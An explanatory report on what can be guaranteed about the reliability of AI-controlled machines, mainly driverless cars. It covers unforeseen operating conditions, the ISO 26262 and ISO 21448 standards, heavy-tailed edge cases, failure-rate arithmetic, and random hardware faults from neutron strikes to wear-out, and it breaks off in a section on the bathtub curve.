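# Unforeseen Conditions and Random Hardware Faults: What Can Be Guaranteed About AI-Controlled Machines

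## What are unforeseen conditions and random hardware faults, and what does a reliability guarantee promise?

An AI-controlled machine is a physical machine whose perception, decisions or movements depend on a learned model, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and many warehouse robots and delivery drones are also AI-controlled. Like any machine, they can break. They can also do something dangerous while in perfect working order, because they have met a situation their makers didn't foresee.

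Unforeseen conditions are operating conditions that nobody planned for, such as a kind of weather, a road layout or a way of crossing the street. A random hardware fault is a physical defect or disturbance in a chip, sensor or motor whose timing can be predicted only as a probability. A reliability guarantee is a claim about how rarely the machine will fail under specified circumstances. This report does not cover faults that attackers cause on purpose.

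### One car, from sensor to brakes

A driverless car approaching a pedestrian crossing at dusk senses its surroundings with cameras, which pick up colour and detail; lidar, which measures distance with laser light; and radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues what can disrupt each of them. A low sun or a raindrop on the lens can spoil part of the camera image. Fog scatters the lidar's light and shortens its range. Radar works well in fog and darkness, but radio waves that bounce between reflective surfaces can produce "ghost" objects that aren't there.

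All of that can happen to healthy sensors, but sensors also wear out. Camera pixels die, a lidar's laser diode dims, and a radar's amplifier weakens. The surroundings can also damage a sensor. For example, laser light from a lidar can permanently destroy camera pixels, so a brief exposure on the road can leave the car with a hardware fault until someone replaces the camera.

The sensor data goes to a chip, often an accelerator that specialises in the arithmetic of learned models. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) describes one way such a chip can degrade. Voltage stress shifts the threshold at which its transistors switch, which causes timing errors that lower the model's accuracy. The chip can keep running while this happens. Other faults come and go, and *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives examples of two kinds. Electromagnetic interference can flip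 a bit of sensor data, which is a transient fault because it passes and leaves the component undamaged. A lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures is an intermittent fault.

Even when the sensors and chip both work, the model can misread the scene. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on the highway.

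Further along, planning software chooses a path, and control software turns the path into commands for the steering and brakes. Where a fault occurs in this chain seems to matter a good deal. *FaultGene* (2026), a method for generating tests of driving computers, compared bit flips in the perception, planning and control software, inserting one, three or five of them in each of three driving scenarios. Flips in perception generally did the least damage and flips in control the most, because a wrong control command acts directly on the vehicle. The comparison covered only one driving system in those scenarios, so the ordering may not hold for every car. The surroundings matter again at the wheels, because even brakes that work perfectly need a road with some grip.

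### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. In ISO 26262, the main international standard on malfunctions in road-vehicle electronics, a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component or a system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. In the car at the crossing, a damaged memory cell would be the fault, a wrong distance to the pedestrian would be the error, and not braking would be the failure.

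A fault does not always lead to a failure. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault dormant until it causes an error, and they point out that many errors never affect what the system delivers. A damaged memory cell has no effect if no program reads it. A wrong distance computed from one camera frame may be corrected when the next frame arrives. Whether something counts as a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. When a chip stops working, the chip has failed, but the car has only a fault, and a second chip may take over.

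Published work does not use these terms consistently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a software-engineering standard that defines a fault as the manifestation of an error, which nearly reverses the order in the definitions above. Possenti and colleagues deliberately extend "fault" to include fog and glare. It makes more sense to treat fog as an operating condition, since nothing in the car is broken. Because usage varies, anyone comparing published fault counts has to check which definition each count uses.

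### Random faults, systematic faults, and the model that is simply wrong

A solder joint that cracks in one car after six years is a random hardware fault. A programmer's mistake that makes every car of the same type misread its speed on February 29 is a systematic fault. Such a flaw is present in every copy and appears whenever its trigger occurs.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) attributes random hardware failures to physical degradation. Parts degrade at different speeds, so equipment with many parts fails "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (i.e. random) times", according to the IEC's general safety standard, as quoted in the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems*. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from its cause and that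 only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can remove. Replacing the part with an identical new one therefore does not fix it. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* reproduces another definition, which distinguishes the two kinds of failure by probability. Under that definition, a systematic failure occurs with a probability of 1 once the right conditions are present.

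A model's tendency to mistake a road sign for a car looks like a systematic fault, because every car with the same model shares the weakness and the same input on the same healthy hardware will normally trigger it again. ISO concedes that such weaknesses could be considered systematic faults. They aren't random hardware faults, because no part has degraded.

This failure also differs from an ordinary bug. An engineer finds a bug by looking for a mismatch between what the software does and what its specification requires. When a learned model fails, there may be no such mismatch. The training program ran as intended, the chip multiplies the numbers correctly, and no specification lists every arrangement of pixels that counts as a sign. ISO calls this a functional insufficiency, a term that covers both gaps in the specification and limits on what the technology can do. The circumstance that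 exposes it, here the sign on the highway, is the triggering condition.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026), shows how a malfunction analysis can underrate such a weakness. It considers a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to work, such as divided highways with clear lane markings. If the perception software wrongly concludes that the road qualifies, the feature switches on and the driver lets go at the wrong moment. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, the analysis under the malfunction standard put unintended activation in the lowest class, which carries no special safety requirements. A second analysis, under ISO 21448, the companion standard for insufficiencies,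 identified a hazard that could cause severe injuries. The example is constructed, and the paper assumes that the remaining risk is too high, but it shows that a component with the lowest malfunction rating can still be dangerous when it is working normally.

This is why the car industry divides the work between two standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning behaviour, including both systematic failures and random hardware failures (ISO, 2018). It assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448 covers dangerous behaviour without such a malfunction, including in scenarios that nobody has yet identified. ISO lists its 2022 edition as due for revision. A newer document on artificial intelligence, ISO/PAS 8800, complements both standards.

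The two standards divide hazards by cause, but causes can overlap or combine. ISO 26262 covers a cracked lens and ISO 21448 covers a scene that the model cannot interpret, but ISO's own overview assigns the effects of weather and electromagnetic interference to both. A slightly dim lidar in light fog is even harder to classify, because the dimness and the fog might each be harmless alone. Possenti and colleagues had to create a separate category for such combinations.

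### Not knowing when, and not knowing what

These categories involve two different kinds of uncertainty. A fleet operator who has run thousands of lidar units over time knows that laser diodes fail. The operator doesn't know which one will fail next or when, but can estimate a failure rate from past failures and hours of use and plan spare parts and backups around it. More data improves the estimate.

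No one can estimate the rate of an event that has never occurred and that no one has thought of, because records such as crash databases have no category for it and nothing to count. ISO allows for this by treating insufficiencies as either known or unknown at a given point in a system's life.

Some conditions in a machine's surroundings are measurable, such as how often it snows in a city, while some hardware faults are unforeseen, because a chip can fail through a mechanism that nobody has seen before. Engineers can partly account for unforeseen causes by counting all crashes, whatever their cause, and dividing by the miles driven. But the resulting rate is of little use for predicting the next surprise unless the coming miles resemble the ones already driven.

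The distinction helps with a disagreement over whether a learned model can have a failure rate. Khlaaf argues that techniques which assume random failures are unsuited to finding the design problems behind a model's mistakes. Yet *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives the malfunction of a learned sign detector a probability budget in a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a larger one. It lists the model's insufficient performance separately from random hardware failures. Both positions are defensible. A detector has a measurable error rate over a fixed mix of signs, weather and lighting. However, that rate depends on the mix as well as the detector, so a new kind of sign can suddenly change it even if the detector stays the same.

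### Failure rates and FIT

A failure rate is the number of failures to expect per hour or per mile. Electronic parts fail so rarely that engineers measure their failure rates in FIT, short for "failures in time". One FIT is one failure per billion device-hours, so a chip rated at 10 FIT has an expected rate of 0.00000001 failures per hour (10 ÷ 1,000,000,000).

If 4,000 cars each carry one such chip and run all year, the fleet accumulates 4,000 × 8,760 hours = 35,040,000 device-hours. Multiplying by the hourly failure rate gives about 0.35 expected failures a year, or roughly one every three years across the fleet. If the chips fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.35), or about 30%. Common-cause failures, in which one event such as a power surge disables several chips together, would make the 30% figure wrong even if the long-run average of 0.35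 were still right.

For a single car, the same rate works out to one failure in about 11,400 years. This doesn't mean that any chip will last that long, because the rate describes only the middle of a component's life. Electronic Design's *Know Your Safety Application Notes (Part 1)* (2025) explains that failures are more common early on, when manufacturing defects show up, and late, when parts wear out. Published tables, such as the one that iTeh's *Electric components* describes, give generic rates under reference conditions, and engineers adjust them for the environment in which the part will work.

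A FIT figure also counts failures of a part, while most people care about harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That is numerically one FIT, but it applies to catastrophes, which a chip failure may not cause and which can happen while every chip is working.

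An incident count needs a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, to be meaningful. Twelve emergency stops could be an excellent record or a terrible one, depending on the distance covered. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, complain that operators of AI systems rarely record exposure, so published incident counts can't be used as rates.

### What a guarantee can promise

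Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. The claim "the car is 99.9% reliable" has none of these. Claims that meet these requirements take three broad forms, and people call all of them "guarantees".

A statistical bound is an upper limit on a rate, given with a stated level of confidence. An example is that this version of the car, within its ODD, has an injury crash less than once every N million miles, with 95% confidence. ISO 21448 distinguishes the acceptable level of risk, which a company might derive from ordinary traffic statistics, from the validation target, which is the test result that would support the claim of having reached that level. The target might be a certain number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. A statistical bound can be established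 without knowing what causes the crashes, but the test miles must resemble the miles the car will later drive.

A proof starts from assumptions and needs no sample of miles. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, begins to brake within half a second of detecting an obstacle, and slows by at least 6 metres per second every second. It covers at most 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, or 26.25 metres in all. If it detects every stationary obstacle at least 30 metres ahead, it will always stop in time, and this conclusion needs no confidence level such as 95%. On ice, where the car might slow by only 2 metres per second every second, the stopping distance grows to 63.75 metres, and the proof is still correct but no longer applies. The guarantee depends even more on the assumption that the car detects every obstacle, which is an assumption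 about a learned model.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can include bounds and proofs, along with hardware failure rates, test reports and the engineers' reasons for believing that they have missed nothing important. Because it can draw on so many kinds of evidence, it is the only one of the three that can deal with the whole car, but someone has to judge the argument, and a persuasive argument may still leave out the hazard that matters. Pan and colleagues describe a similar argument, the "reliability case", which they think should state in advance what would make its evidence invalid. One such change is a new version of the model, so after retraining, the company has to document the change and repeat the tests that it affects.

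## Why can't dangerous operating conditions be listed in advance?

A safety case can leave out an important hazard because nobody has a complete list of hazards to check it against. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road". An edge case is a rare situation that the machine's makers haven't prepared it for. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example in *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020). A test car in Australia had trouble with kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet were on the ground when it estimated how far away the animal was.

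No one can list every dangerous condition in advance, for four reasons: conditions combine in too many ways, there are too many rare kinds of event, the world keeps changing, and a learned model has no full specification that would show which conditions are dangerous to it. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

### Combinations multiply

Suppose engineers describe every drive with 12 factors, such as rain, light, road surface and traffic density, and allow five values for each. That makes 5^12, or about 244 million, cases. Testing them all at one minute each would take about 465 years.

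With 12 factors, 1,000 simulators running in parallel would finish in under six months. But 12 factors describe a street very crudely, and with 18, the same simulators would need about 7,300 years.

Engineers can avoid much of this work by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Twelve factors form 66 pairs, and each pair of factors has 25 pairs of values, so there are 1,650 pairs of values to cover. A single test covers 66 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. One test might combine ice with a low sun, and another might combine ice with heavy traffic. If every danger came from one or two of the listed values, these tests would include all of the dangers.

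But some dangers may arise only when more than two conditions occur together. Koopman and two colleagues describe an iced-over road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Each of these conditions is ordinary, and tests that cover every pair of conditions may never include all four at once. The 12 factors have 309,375 possible four-way combinations, and a set of 40 tests can include at most 19,800 of them, or about 6%.

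Dividing each factor into five values also leaves gaps. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman imagines a model that has learned from dry days and wet days but not from a road that is still damp after rain. The model might treat the damp road as fully dry or fully wet, and a test plan with only those two values would never reveal this.

The number of combinations is probably the weakest of the four reasons, because many combinations make no difference to the car and engineers can sample the rest. However, sampling works only for factors that someone has thought to write down. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. In the first case, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. In the second, it has to wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow".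 Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but few engineers would think to include whether the pole is fixed in the ground among their 12 factors.

### Rare events add up

Even if engineers could test every combination they had thought of, they would still face events they hadn't. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise about once every million miles. Each car drives a billion test miles, and engineers then fix every kind of surprise they have seen.

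| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | Almost certainly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | Far longer, if the fixes work | 1.01 million miles |

Before the tests, nobody could tell the cars apart by their overall rate of surprises. Afterwards, Car A may have no surprises left, while Car B has only about 1% fewer after roughly 1,000 fixes, because each fix removes just one of 100,000 kinds, or 0.001% of the total. If each kind were ten times as common, occurring once in 10 billion miles, Car B would meet a surprise every 100,000 miles, and each fix would still remove only 0.001% of them.

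Koopman's Car B would need about 230 billion test miles to get rid of 90% of its surprises this way, more than 1,000 times the 200 million miles in the title of Waymo's article.

Statisticians call a distribution like Car B's heavy-tailed, because kinds of event that are each very rare together make up a large share of the total. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that a heavy tail could prevent a company from ever reaching acceptable safety by driving its cars and fixing each failure it finds. Whether real roads are like this is an open question, and Koopman's slide on the subject is titled "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)".

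The argument also depends on each fix handling only one kind of surprise. If learning about kangaroos also taught the car to handle wallabies and bouncing balls, the tail would shrink much faster. Supporters of end-to-end driving, in which a single learned model turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, expect something like this. Tech Brew (2026) quotes one who says such cars can work through scenarios they have never seen, and another who says a car that can reason about human behaviour needs far less data than one that learns by rote. Waymo uses a model that interprets both images and language to help with scenes far outside its ordinary training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. But Waymo says these models are too slow to control the car in real time.

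There is also evidence that retraining can fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* story about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. School buses are common, so it's hard to be confident that retraining will fix a whole family of rarer cases.

In *driving the long tail*, Mobileye, which sells driving systems, gives a mathematical reason to expect slow progress. It assumes that the i-th most common situation has a probability proportional to i^(−β), and derives a learning exponent of (β − 1)/2β, which is 0.1 when β is 1.25. If error shrinks in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, halving it takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much data. This applies to a model trained on situations in the proportions in which they occur in ordinary driving. A company can do better by seeking out rare examples, but it has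 to know what to look for.

### Estimating what is still unseen

A company can estimate how much of the tail of rare events it has missed, even though it doesn't know what those events are. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once by the total number of events observed. The result approximates the probability that the next event will be of a kind never seen before.

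Suppose a fleet has logged 200 surprises, and 30 kinds appear in the log exactly once. The chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. This works because kinds seen only once came close to being missed, so if there are many of them, there are probably many others that the fleet hasn't yet encountered.

With this estimate, a company can tell from its own log which of Koopman's two cars it has. Each car would log about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. In Car A's log, hardly any kinds of surprise would appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is new would be close to zero. In Car B's log, about 990 kinds would appear only once, so the chance would be about 99%. Those 990 new kinds in a billion miles also work out to one unseen surprise every 1.01 million miles, the same figure Koopman reaches by working in the opposite direction.

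The estimate is valid only if past and future events come from the same distribution, so the world and the car both have to stay the same. The events should also be independent, and often they aren't. Koopman and colleagues point out that Halloween costumes, blizzards and clock changes can expose a whole fleet to unexpected conditions at once. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort the events, since "animal in the road" might count as one kind or fifty. It also doesn't measure how much harm the next new kind will do.

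### The world changes, and so does the car

Electric scooters, new road signs and new kinds of vehicle can all appear after testing ends. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for complete ignorance, in which the engineers' model does not include what will happen. Adee distinguishes this from randomness and from ordinary gaps in knowledge, and concludes that engineers can never rule it out for a car on public roads.

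The car also changes, so a list of dangerous conditions applies to only one version of one car. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns that every software update could invalidate earlier driving experience. In *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a doctoral thesis written with Volkswagen, Zhu (2025) explains how an update can turn a harmless condition into a dangerous one. A sticker on a traffic sign doesn't affect a car that looks up signs on a map, but if the next version reads signs with a camera, the same sticker might cause it to misread one.

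This reason alone would make a list outdated rather than impossible to write, which is a less serious problem because manufacturers can keep updating it. The danger lies in the time between a new hazard's first occurrence and the fix. If only one car meets the hazard at first, engineers may have a fix ready before another does, but hundreds of cars may encounter a new Halloween costume on the same evening.

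### No specification to check against

Engineers often can't tell whether a condition is dangerous for a pedestrian detector without testing that particular model. The detector has no specification comparable to a bridge's load limit, which lets engineers tell that an overweight truck is dangerous without driving it across.

Engineers do have a partial specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that some changes to an image should leave the answer the same. For instance, a mirror image of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian, so engineers can generate it as a new example and know its correct label. The paper uses "known unknowns" for unseen examples similar enough to known ones to be labelled this way, and "unknown unknowns" for everything else. According to the paper, it is less clear what to do about the second group.

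The failures can look arbitrary to a person. Koopman's 2018 slides include an example of a detector that missed a person standing next to a light pole. Koopman also recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. It had apparently never been trained in rain or around construction zones, where people wear yellow coats and safety vests. An engineer listing dangerous conditions would be more likely to think of dark clothing at night, and might well consider bright yellow a safety measure.

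Koopman says that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake by a driverless car is by definition an edge case, because the car had too little training for the situation. This definition rightly includes ordinary scenes, which can be dangerous when a model is driving. But it doesn't help to list dangerous scenes in advance, because a scene qualifies only after the car has failed in it.

The missing specification is the most basic of the four reasons. Even if the world never changed and engineers had a list of everything that can happen on a road, the list wouldn't show which situations a given model gets wrong. If the list were short, they could test every situation on it, but there are too many combinations and rare events to do that.

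### ISO 21448 and its four areas

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), divides the scenarios a car might meet into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. It does not require a complete list of dangerous conditions.

Stopping for a pedestrian in clear daylight might be known and not hazardous. Braking hard for a misread road sign becomes known and hazardous once somebody discovers the problem. The kangaroo was hazardous, and unknown until the car encountered one. The last area contains situations that nobody has considered but the car would handle well.

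The process is meant to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Engineers look for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that expose them. When they discover a hazardous scenario, it becomes known, and they can improve the system, restrict where or when it works, or have it hand over control to someone else. If the change works, the scenario is no longer hazardous. Engineers test the known scenarios directly and evaluate the risk from unknown ones separately. According to *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary by the automotive standards body ASAM, the aim for unknown hazardous scenarios is to make the likelihood of encountering one sufficiently low.

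This is a sensible way to organise the work, but engineers can't measure the unknown hazardous area by counting the scenarios they have moved out of it. Car B's engineers could move 1,000 scenarios out and improve the car by only 1%. Koopman thinks covering 90% of edge cases can be enough for a system that steps in when a driver makes a mistake, because helping nine times out of ten is still useful. A driverless car has no driver to handle the remaining 10% of edge cases.

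Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that ISO 21448 allows for improvement after release but still assumes that the car will be acceptably safe on its first day. That level of safety may be impossible to establish in advance if dangerous conditions have a heavy-tailed distribution. They prefer UL 4600, a standard Koopman helped write, which requires companies to track safety indicators in the field and to treat their initial expectation of safety as uncertain.

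### Methods for finding triggering conditions

Some methods start with a known danger and work backwards. In a cause tree, engineers trace a hazard such as sudden braking to an insufficiency and then to a triggering condition. Zhu points out that this organises triggering conditions engineers already know about, but gives little help in finding new ones.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is more exploratory. Engineers first draw the system as a set of controllers and the commands that pass between them. They then consider how each command could be unsafe, for example if the command to brake doesn't come, comes too late or stops too soon. Finally, they imagine the circumstances that could cause each of these failures. According to *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), ISO 21448 favours methods like STPA when engineers don't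 understand well enough how the system interacts with its surroundings.

Zhu finds the last step of STPA too loose, because a braking command may fail to come in countless situations and experts have to brainstorm a few of them. Zhu's alternative starts with real driving scenes. Experts divide a scene into phases, work out what dangerous manoeuvre the car might make in each, then go through every object in the scene and every stage of the car's software, asking what could cause that manoeuvre.

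In 2022, sixteen experts tried to list dangerous operating conditions in four workshops, using ten scenes from 192 minutes of driving in Hamburg. They found 122 difficult conditions, of which 107 came up in only one scene each. The other 15 came up in at least two scenes each, which makes at least 137 finds in total. The list was still unfinished. By a rough Good–Turing calculation, the chance that the next find would be new was as high as 107 ÷ 137, or 78%. This estimate applies to the experts' ideas and is a poor guide to how often the conditions occur, because experts in a workshop don't produce a random sample of road events.

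The 122 conditions fell into eight groups, such as blocked views, poor road conditions and ambiguous lane markings. One fix might therefore cover many cases, although a group like "road user behaviour" is too broad for any single fix. In the last workshop, the experts found 20 conditions by analysing a scene and 43 in a session without one. They had warmed up by then, and the comparison is small, but it suggests that the length of such a list depends heavily on how people make it. Zhu accepts that the method cannot prove a list complete.

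Driving records can reveal conditions that experts overlook. Disengagements, when a safety driver takes over from the automated system, are one useful source. Zhu built software that turns disengagements from Volkswagen's test cars in Hamburg into simulated scenes. In one case, a car turning left detected a cyclist on the crossing but failed to give way, so the safety driver took over. The car's record of that moment contained 163 objects, but only three mattered for recreating the situation. The software corrects the recorded sizes and types of objects, removes those that were irrelevant or not really there, and tries to add those that the sensors missed.

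That last repair is difficult because the driver may have had to intervene due to an object that the car never detected. Disengagement records also contain only situations that a test car has already encountered. They can show that a known kind of scene is harder than expected, but they include few of the rarest situations.

Statistical analysis can find patterns that no single incident would reveal. Adee studied vehicles that a lidar-based system had failed to detect. The experts' initial model included causes such as blocked views, reflections and weather. Tests on the data then pointed to another triggering condition, traffic density, which Adee added. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* describes running two different autopilots in the same car and recording when they disagree. This can flag a difficult scene without anyone describing it first, but it fails if both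 autopilots make the same mistake.

By 2026, companies were automating much of this search. Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic to look for poor driving in the millions of road miles its cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo still considers driving without a human on board irreplaceable, because it reveals situations that human supervisors and simulations can mask.

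### Does a narrow operational design domain solve the problem?

If a car can't handle snow, fog or busy junctions, its makers can leave them out of its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive itself.

This greatly reduces the number of combinations to test. If the ODD allows only two values for each of the 12 factors instead of five, the number of cases falls from 244 million to 4,096, and one simulator can test them all in under three days. A narrow ODD can also remove whole families of rare events, such as those involving crossing traffic if the machine stays on divided highways, or weather if it stays inside a warehouse.

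Limiting a machine's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in, doesn't remove the surprises inside that domain. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) argues that even in simple environments, cars have to cope with objects and conditions that nobody has tested them against. An ODD limited to dry roads still includes dry roads with spilled oil or sand on them. Other machines have the same problem. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a project on inspection drones for underground mines, where there is no road traffic or GPS reception. A drone can still lose its signal and then have to find its own way back without hitting the walls or, in the worst case, causing an explosion.

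A narrow ODD also has to be enforced. A locked gate can keep a robot inside its warehouse, but no barrier keeps a car off a public road when it starts to rain. A human driver who sees a storm coming can take over or pull off the road. Koopman and Widen argue that a car with no human driver has to avoid leaving its ODD by itself, and respond safely if events force it out, such as a downpour on a day with a sunny forecast. Floods can also force a car out of its ODD, and they have caught out driverless taxis in service.

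Rain is a relatively easy boundary to detect, because engineers know about it and can fit a sensor for it. A boundary that nobody has thought of is much harder. Koopman and Widen give the example of a model that was trained on too few examples of people in yellow clothing and so fails to recognise a construction worker directing traffic. This can happen even when the road, weather and time of day are all within the written ODD. Software that flags unfamiliar inputs might catch the problem, but otherwise the car drives on as if the worker weren't there.

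## Where do random hardware faults come from, and why do checks miss them?

A hardware fault can also keep a car from detecting the worker in yellow. Its model may have been trained on thousands of examples of people in yellow clothing, but the chip that runs the model can still get the arithmetic wrong. A faulty chip can pass its factory tests, work normally for months and give no warning when it makes a mistake.

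### Physical causes

At sea level, about 13 neutrons from cosmic rays pass through each square centimetre every hour. Most have no effect on a chip, but occasionally one releases charge in the silicon. If enough charge collects at a transistor, a stored 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. Alpha particles from the chip's packaging can do the same (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, *ITHICA*, 2026).

A dip in the supply voltage makes transistors switch more slowly. If a signal arrives late, the chip may store the previous value instead of the new one. A deeper dip can restart the whole computer. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an electric vehicle whose AI controller resets this way.

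Heat can also upset a chip's timing, and it does lasting damage. Each time a circuit board warms up and cools down, its materials expand and shrink by different amounts, which slowly cracks the solder joints. Vibration strains the same joints. Lin and Zhang describe robot controller boards that fail because of vibration and dust on the factory floor, but only as an illustration, without failure counts.

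Other parts wear out differently. In *Machines that know they are aging*, Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar (2026) imagine an underwater robot that has inspected pipelines for two years. Its battery holds only part of its original charge, because every charging cycle leaves a thin film on the electrodes, and its depth sensors have drifted. Sensor drift is hard to detect because the readings still look plausible. In motors, bearings wear, and heat breaks down the insulation on the windings until they short-circuit.

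Some chips leave the factory with manufacturing defects. These usually affect a different spot on each chip, whereas a design bug affects most or all chips of a type and is therefore a systematic fault. Some defects cause errors immediately, but others get worse with use, so the chip passes its tests and starts to fail weeks or months later.

### Transient, intermittent and permanent faults

Neutron strikes cause transient faults, and cracked solder joints can cause intermittent ones. A burnt-out motor winding is a permanent fault because it stays broken until someone replaces it.

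A permanent fault is easy to mistake for a transient one, because the defect may cause errors only under certain conditions. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe a memory fault in a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic for large AI models. The GPU passed every test after a restart, but the same fault returned a month later. So if a car's computer works again after a restart, that is little evidence that its chip is sound.

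### Estimating a fault rate

Engineers estimate how often neutrons will upset a chip by putting it in a neutron beam. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, used beams of about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, so one second delivered as many neutrons as 31 years at sea level. They ran object detectors and other models on GPUs, counted the wrong outputs and divided by the total number of neutrons that had hit each square centimetre. Multiplying the result by 13, the number of neutrons that hit a square centimetre each hour at sea level, gives errors per hour there. They kept errors below one per 1,000 runs so that two neutrons were unlikely to upset the same run, which would almost never happen outside the beam.

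*Evaluation of Single Event Effect on RK3588 Neural Processing Unit* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI chip in this way and counted 14,018 errors after 8.25 billion neutrons per square centimetre. That converts roughly to 0.000022 errors per hour, or one about every five years of continuous use. This is around 22,000 FIT (failures per billion device-hours), while *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators* (Omland, Peng and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit for safety-critical functions in cars at 10 FIT. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the limit counts failures, while nearly all of the 14,018 errors were changes in the model's accuracy or speed, some of them improvements.

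The conversion also depends on where the chip is and which model it runs. Cecchetto, García Alía and colleagues (2021), in *0.1–10 MeV Neutron Soft Error Rate in Accelerator and Atmospheric Environments*, found that lower-energy neutrons can add significantly to the errors in modern memory, so an estimate has to match the mix of neutron energies at the altitude where the machine will work. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues ran six image-recognition models on a low-power AI chip in a neutron beam, and the failure rate varied with the model's design. A software update that changes the model could therefore alter a car's hardware failure rate.

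For ageing, engineers run parts hot and convert the test hours into hours of normal use. The usual multiplier comes from the Arrhenius equation:

e^[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here the temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy needed to trigger the change that causes the wear. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, 1,000 hours of testing at 125°C represent about 78,000 hours of use at 55°C, or nearly nine years. If the chip actually runs at 85°C, the same test represents only 13 months. If E is 0.5 instead of 0.7, the test represents about two and a half years at 55°C. The equation doesn't cover vibration or dust.

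Field returns, the parts that customers send back, reflect real use but are hard to interpret. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google returns less than 10% of its defective chips to their suppliers, choosing the ones that look most worth analysing. The suppliers could not reproduce the problem in 36% of the returned chips, and another 7% were damaged in transit. A failure rate based only on confirmed defects would leave out both groups.

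Omland and colleagues calculate a program's overall failure rate by averaging its rates in the different conditions in which it runs, weighted by the share of time spent in each. If a car spends 10% of its time in heat that makes faults 20 times as frequent, its overall fault rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 times the normal rate. Two identical cars, one in Oslo and one in Phoenix, could therefore have quite different rates.

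### Early failures, steady running and wear-out

Engineers call the pattern of early failures, steady running and late wear-out the bathtub curve, after its shape. A common formula for each phase is the Weibull failure rate, (b/c) × (t/c)^(b−1), where t is the part's age and c sets the timescale. The rate falls with age if b is below 1, stays constant if b is 1 and rises if b is above 1.

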